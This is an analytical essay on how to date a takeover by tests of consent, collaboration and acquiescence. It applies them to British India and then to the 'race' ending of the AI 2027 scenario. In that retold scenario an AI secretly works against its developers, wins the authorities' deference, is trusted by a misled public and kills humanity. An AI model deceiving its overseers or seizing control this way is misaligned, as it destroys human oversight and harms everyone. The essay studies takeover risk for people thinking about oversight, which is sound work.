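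The order matters less if people can't later withdraw their consent. Indians such as Naoroji could withdraw theirs to British rule. A public that hands power to AI systems and can still take it back has done something like hiring a manager. If it can't take the power back, the consent of those who agreed doesn't extend to their grandchildren, who will live under AI rule without having been asked.

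## Dating a takeover by each test

If it matters whether people accept their rulers before or after losing the power to remove them, anyone judging a takeover has to date both events. An observer should make five decisions, in this order, before looking at the evidence:

1. Name the population whose acceptance counts.
2. Choose the kind of acceptance required: consent, collaboration or acquiescence.
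3. Choose the signs that will count as evidence of it.
4. Set a period over which the signs must hold without a break.
5. State what would reverse the verdict.

Deciding in advance matters because Indian history has enough turning points to support almost any answer. If the population is Bengal alone, an observer could date the conquest to 1765, because no Indian ruler seriously threatened the Company's hold on the province after its victory at Buxar in 1764, and most Bengali villagers did not rebel in 1857. But if Upper Burma counts as part of India, as it officially did until 1937, no date before the 1890s is plausible, because guerrillas fought the British there for years after the annexation.

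If the holding period is too short, a lull could be mistaken for a settlement. A longer period reduces that risk but delays the answer. If the period is 25 years and the signs first appear in 1859, the takeover dates from 1859, but nobody can say so until 1884.

### Four dates for British India

In the table below, the population is everyone in the provinces that Britain governed directly, except Burma. The collaboration test covers only Indian soldiers, police and officials. The holding period is 25 years, about long enough for a generation to grow up under one government, which is how La Boétie thought submission became habit. A verdict of acquiescence lapses if the government loses control of several districts at once, and a verdict of dependable collaboration lapses if a mutiny spreads beyond a single station.

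| Test | Date, judging in 1856 | Date, judging in 1947 | When it lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival able to dislodge the ruler | 1849, too recent to confirm | 1859 | Not before the British left |
| General acquiescence | 1849, too recent to confirm | 1859 | 1942 |
| Dependable collaboration | 1765 | 1859 | 1946 |
| Consent | Never | Never | Does not apply |

By the **no-rival** test, the British takeover of India dates to 1859 if "dislodge" means taking a province by force and holding it for months. The Sikh kingdom was the last Indian state that might have done this. Its army came close to defeating the British at Ferozeshah in December 1845, and the Company annexed the kingdom in 1849. The takeover would date to that year if not for the mutiny of 1857. The rebels held Delhi from May to September, the British did not retake Lucknow until March 1858, and the governor-general declared peace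 only in July 1859. Japan's invasion of north-eastern India in 1944 does not change the date, because it failed. If "dislodge" means driving the British out of India altogether, 1818 is a better date, and the mutiny does not change it, because the rebels never threatened most of the south.

**Acquiescence.** An observer using a five-year holding period would have concluded in 1854 that Indians had acquiesced, three years before much of northern India rebelled. The 25-year period avoids that mistake. If the count restarts in 1859, the period ends in 1884, when Copland's description of a population that paid its taxes and took the Raj for granted fits well. Local revolts continued, but the government did not lose control of several districts at once until 1942. Guha singles out 1857 and 1942 as the two widespread rebellions against British rule.

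On 17 August 1942 the commander-in-chief in India telegraphed London that most areas were improving but trouble was tending to spread to the countryside in parts of Madras, Bengal and the United Provinces. The National Archives' *Civil disobedience* (1942) reproduces the telegram, which also mentions troops patrolling Ahmedabad. Rebels ran the town of Ballia for a few days that month, and in December others set up a government at Tamluk, in Bengal, which lasted until 1944.

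Three weeks after the telegram, Churchill (1942), in *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Report to the House of Commons*, called the course of events "on the whole, reassuring". He was right that the government was regaining control. An observer who thought acquiescence ended only when the government lost several districts for a year, rather than for a few days or weeks, could say that it lasted until 1947. One who counted mass refusal, even without any loss of territory, would say that it lapsed in 1920, when non-cooperation began.

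**Collaboration.** The 1857 mutiny undermines this entry the most. The Company's army had passed the 25-year test by 1790 and kept passing it for another 67 years, because the earlier mutinies at Vellore and Barrackpore each stayed at one station. Then most of the Bengal Army mutinied. An observer would have needed a holding period of more than 92 years to avoid dating the takeover to 1765.

Whether that date was a mistake depends on why the sepoys had obeyed. If David is right that they mutinied over their conditions of service, they may have been dependable for decades and stopped when the terms no longer suited them. In that case the mutiny ended their dependability but does not show that they had never been dependable. But if they had obeyed mainly because each regiment doubted that the others would join a mutiny, the Company could never really depend on them. The table uses this stricter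 view and starts again in 1859.

After that the army passed some hard tests. Two platoons of the Garhwal Rifles refused to act against a crowd at Peshawar in 1930, but the refusal did not spread. Indian troops helped put down the rising of 1942. In February 1946 a mutiny in the Royal Indian Navy spread from Bombay to other ports and involved perhaps 20,000 sailors. If the captured Indian soldiers who joined an army on Japan's side also count, the lapse came in 1942.

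**Consent.** "Never" here means that nobody has shown that most Indians consented at any date. The best evidence for consent in 1942 was that the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, had the approval of the Indian members of his council. Writing from detention that August, Gandhi (1942) replied in *To Lord Linlithgow* that this had no significance, because in India "you can always command such services". He considered such cooperation a further reason for the British to leave. Gandhi was not neutral, but he was right that a government can appoint councillors who agree with it. When Churchill told the Commons that the Congress had rejected Britain's offer of self-government after the war, a Labour member, S. O. Davies, called out that every party had rejected it.

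An observer in 1856 would date the takeover to between 1765 and 1849, depending on the test, or say that it never happened if the test is consent. An observer in 1947 would date it to 1859 by any of the other three tests, because Britain failed all three during the same rebellion. By the consent test, the answer would still be "never", so the tests disagree about the last 88 of the 182 years of British rule.

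### The "race" ending of AI 2027

Nobody can date an AI takeover from historical records, but a published scenario can show how the tests would work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes how a fictional American company might develop AI far more capable than people. It has two endings, "slowdown", in which people keep control, and "race", in which they lose it.

In the race ending, the company's researchers find signs in 2027 that its newest AI is working against them. That October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. December is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. By mid-2028 the AI's successor still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. This resembles the East India Company's early rule in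 Bengal, where the Mughal emperor remained the sovereign in name. During 2029 people realise that AI systems could easily overpower them, but most would not resist, and their trust grows with each week that passes without harm, until the AI kills them in mid-2030.

| Test | Date in the race ending | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No rival able to dislodge the ruler | End of 2027, or 2029 | People lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027. A rival Chinese AI remains until a joint successor replaces both systems in 2029 |
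| Dependable collaboration | Mid-2028 | The authorities almost always accept the AI's recommendations |
| General acquiescence | 2029 | Most people would not resist |
| Consent | Never, or 2029 | People trust the AI, but only because they are wrong about its aims |

The dates are much closer together than in India, but whether acceptance comes before or after the loss of control depends on whose acceptance counts. The committee's comes in October 2027, two months before people lose control, while the public's comes in 2029, more than a year after. The six people who voted to continue decided for everyone else at a time when the decision could still affect the outcome.

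A 25-year holding period is useless here, because everyone is dead about two and a half years after losing control. Even with a one-year period starting in mid-2028, an observer could not announce until mid-2029 that the authorities were collaborating dependably, too late for anyone to act.

The scenario's writers chose the order of events, so the scenario is not evidence that events would happen in that order. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that specific hypotheses can be valuable even when each is unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

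The writers have also changed their forecasts several times. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

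The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. That November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. These dates are close to those in the original scenario, but they are for what AI will be able to do, not for when people would accept its direction or lose control of it.

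### When nobody is left to accept

The end of the scenario is a problem for any acceptance test. Once the AI has killed everyone, it has complete control of the planet, but nobody is left to consent, collaborate, acquiesce or refuse. A test that requires most people to accept their rulers has no answer, because there are no people to form a majority. A test that requires every living subject to accept them is trivially satisfied, since no living subject refuses.

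Guha's scheme has the same difficulty, because it allows no dominance without subordination. The AI's dominance over humanity would end when it killed the last person. Dominance would also end if the subjects threw out their rulers, so the formula alone cannot distinguish a liberation from an extermination. This matters little in a theory of British India, where the rulers wanted taxes and labour from living people. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settler colonies in places like Australia were different because the settlers mainly wanted land. Rulers who want only land may gain nothing from their subjects' acceptance.

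Killing part of the population can also distort the result. Suppose 300 people in a district of 1,000 accept their rulers, and the rulers kill 600 of the other 700. Acceptance rises from 30 per cent to 75 per cent, or 300 of the 400 survivors, although nobody has changed their mind. An observer can prevent this by measuring against the original population and counting the dead among those who did not accept, which keeps acceptance at 30 per cent. If everyone dies, the observer should record an extermination and its date, and not classify it as rule with or without consent.

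### When acceptance comes before the loss of control

An acceptance test can also give a date that is too early. Suppose a country hands most of its government to AI systems in 2035, its people sincerely approve, and they could take the power back until 2050. A test that requires only consent would date the takeover to 2035. But until 2050 the AI systems would govern only as long as people let them. If opponents believed the takeover was complete in 2035, they might give up while they could still reverse it.

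Kokotajlo made a related point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. He thinks this could come years before the milestones people usually watch for. In the race ending, it comes about two and a half years before the killing, so an observer who waited for violence would date the takeover much too late.

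One remedy is to record both when people accepted AI direction and when they could no longer reverse it, and to call a takeover by acceptance complete only after both dates. For the committee in the race ending, this moves the date from October to the end of December 2027. For the public, the date stays at 2029, because people accept AI direction only after they have lost control. Unlike the first three tests, this remedy implies that the British conquest of India was never complete, because Indians ended British rule in 1947 and so had not permanently lost the power to end it.

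The second date is hard to observe. People may lose influence gradually over years, which would make any exact date partly a convention. They may also believe that they can take power back when they no longer can. A government could check by running its hospitals, power grid or tax offices without AI for one day each year and seeing whether this became harder. A successful drill would be better evidence than an opinion poll, but it would show only that people could manage without AI systems that allowed themselves to be switched off.
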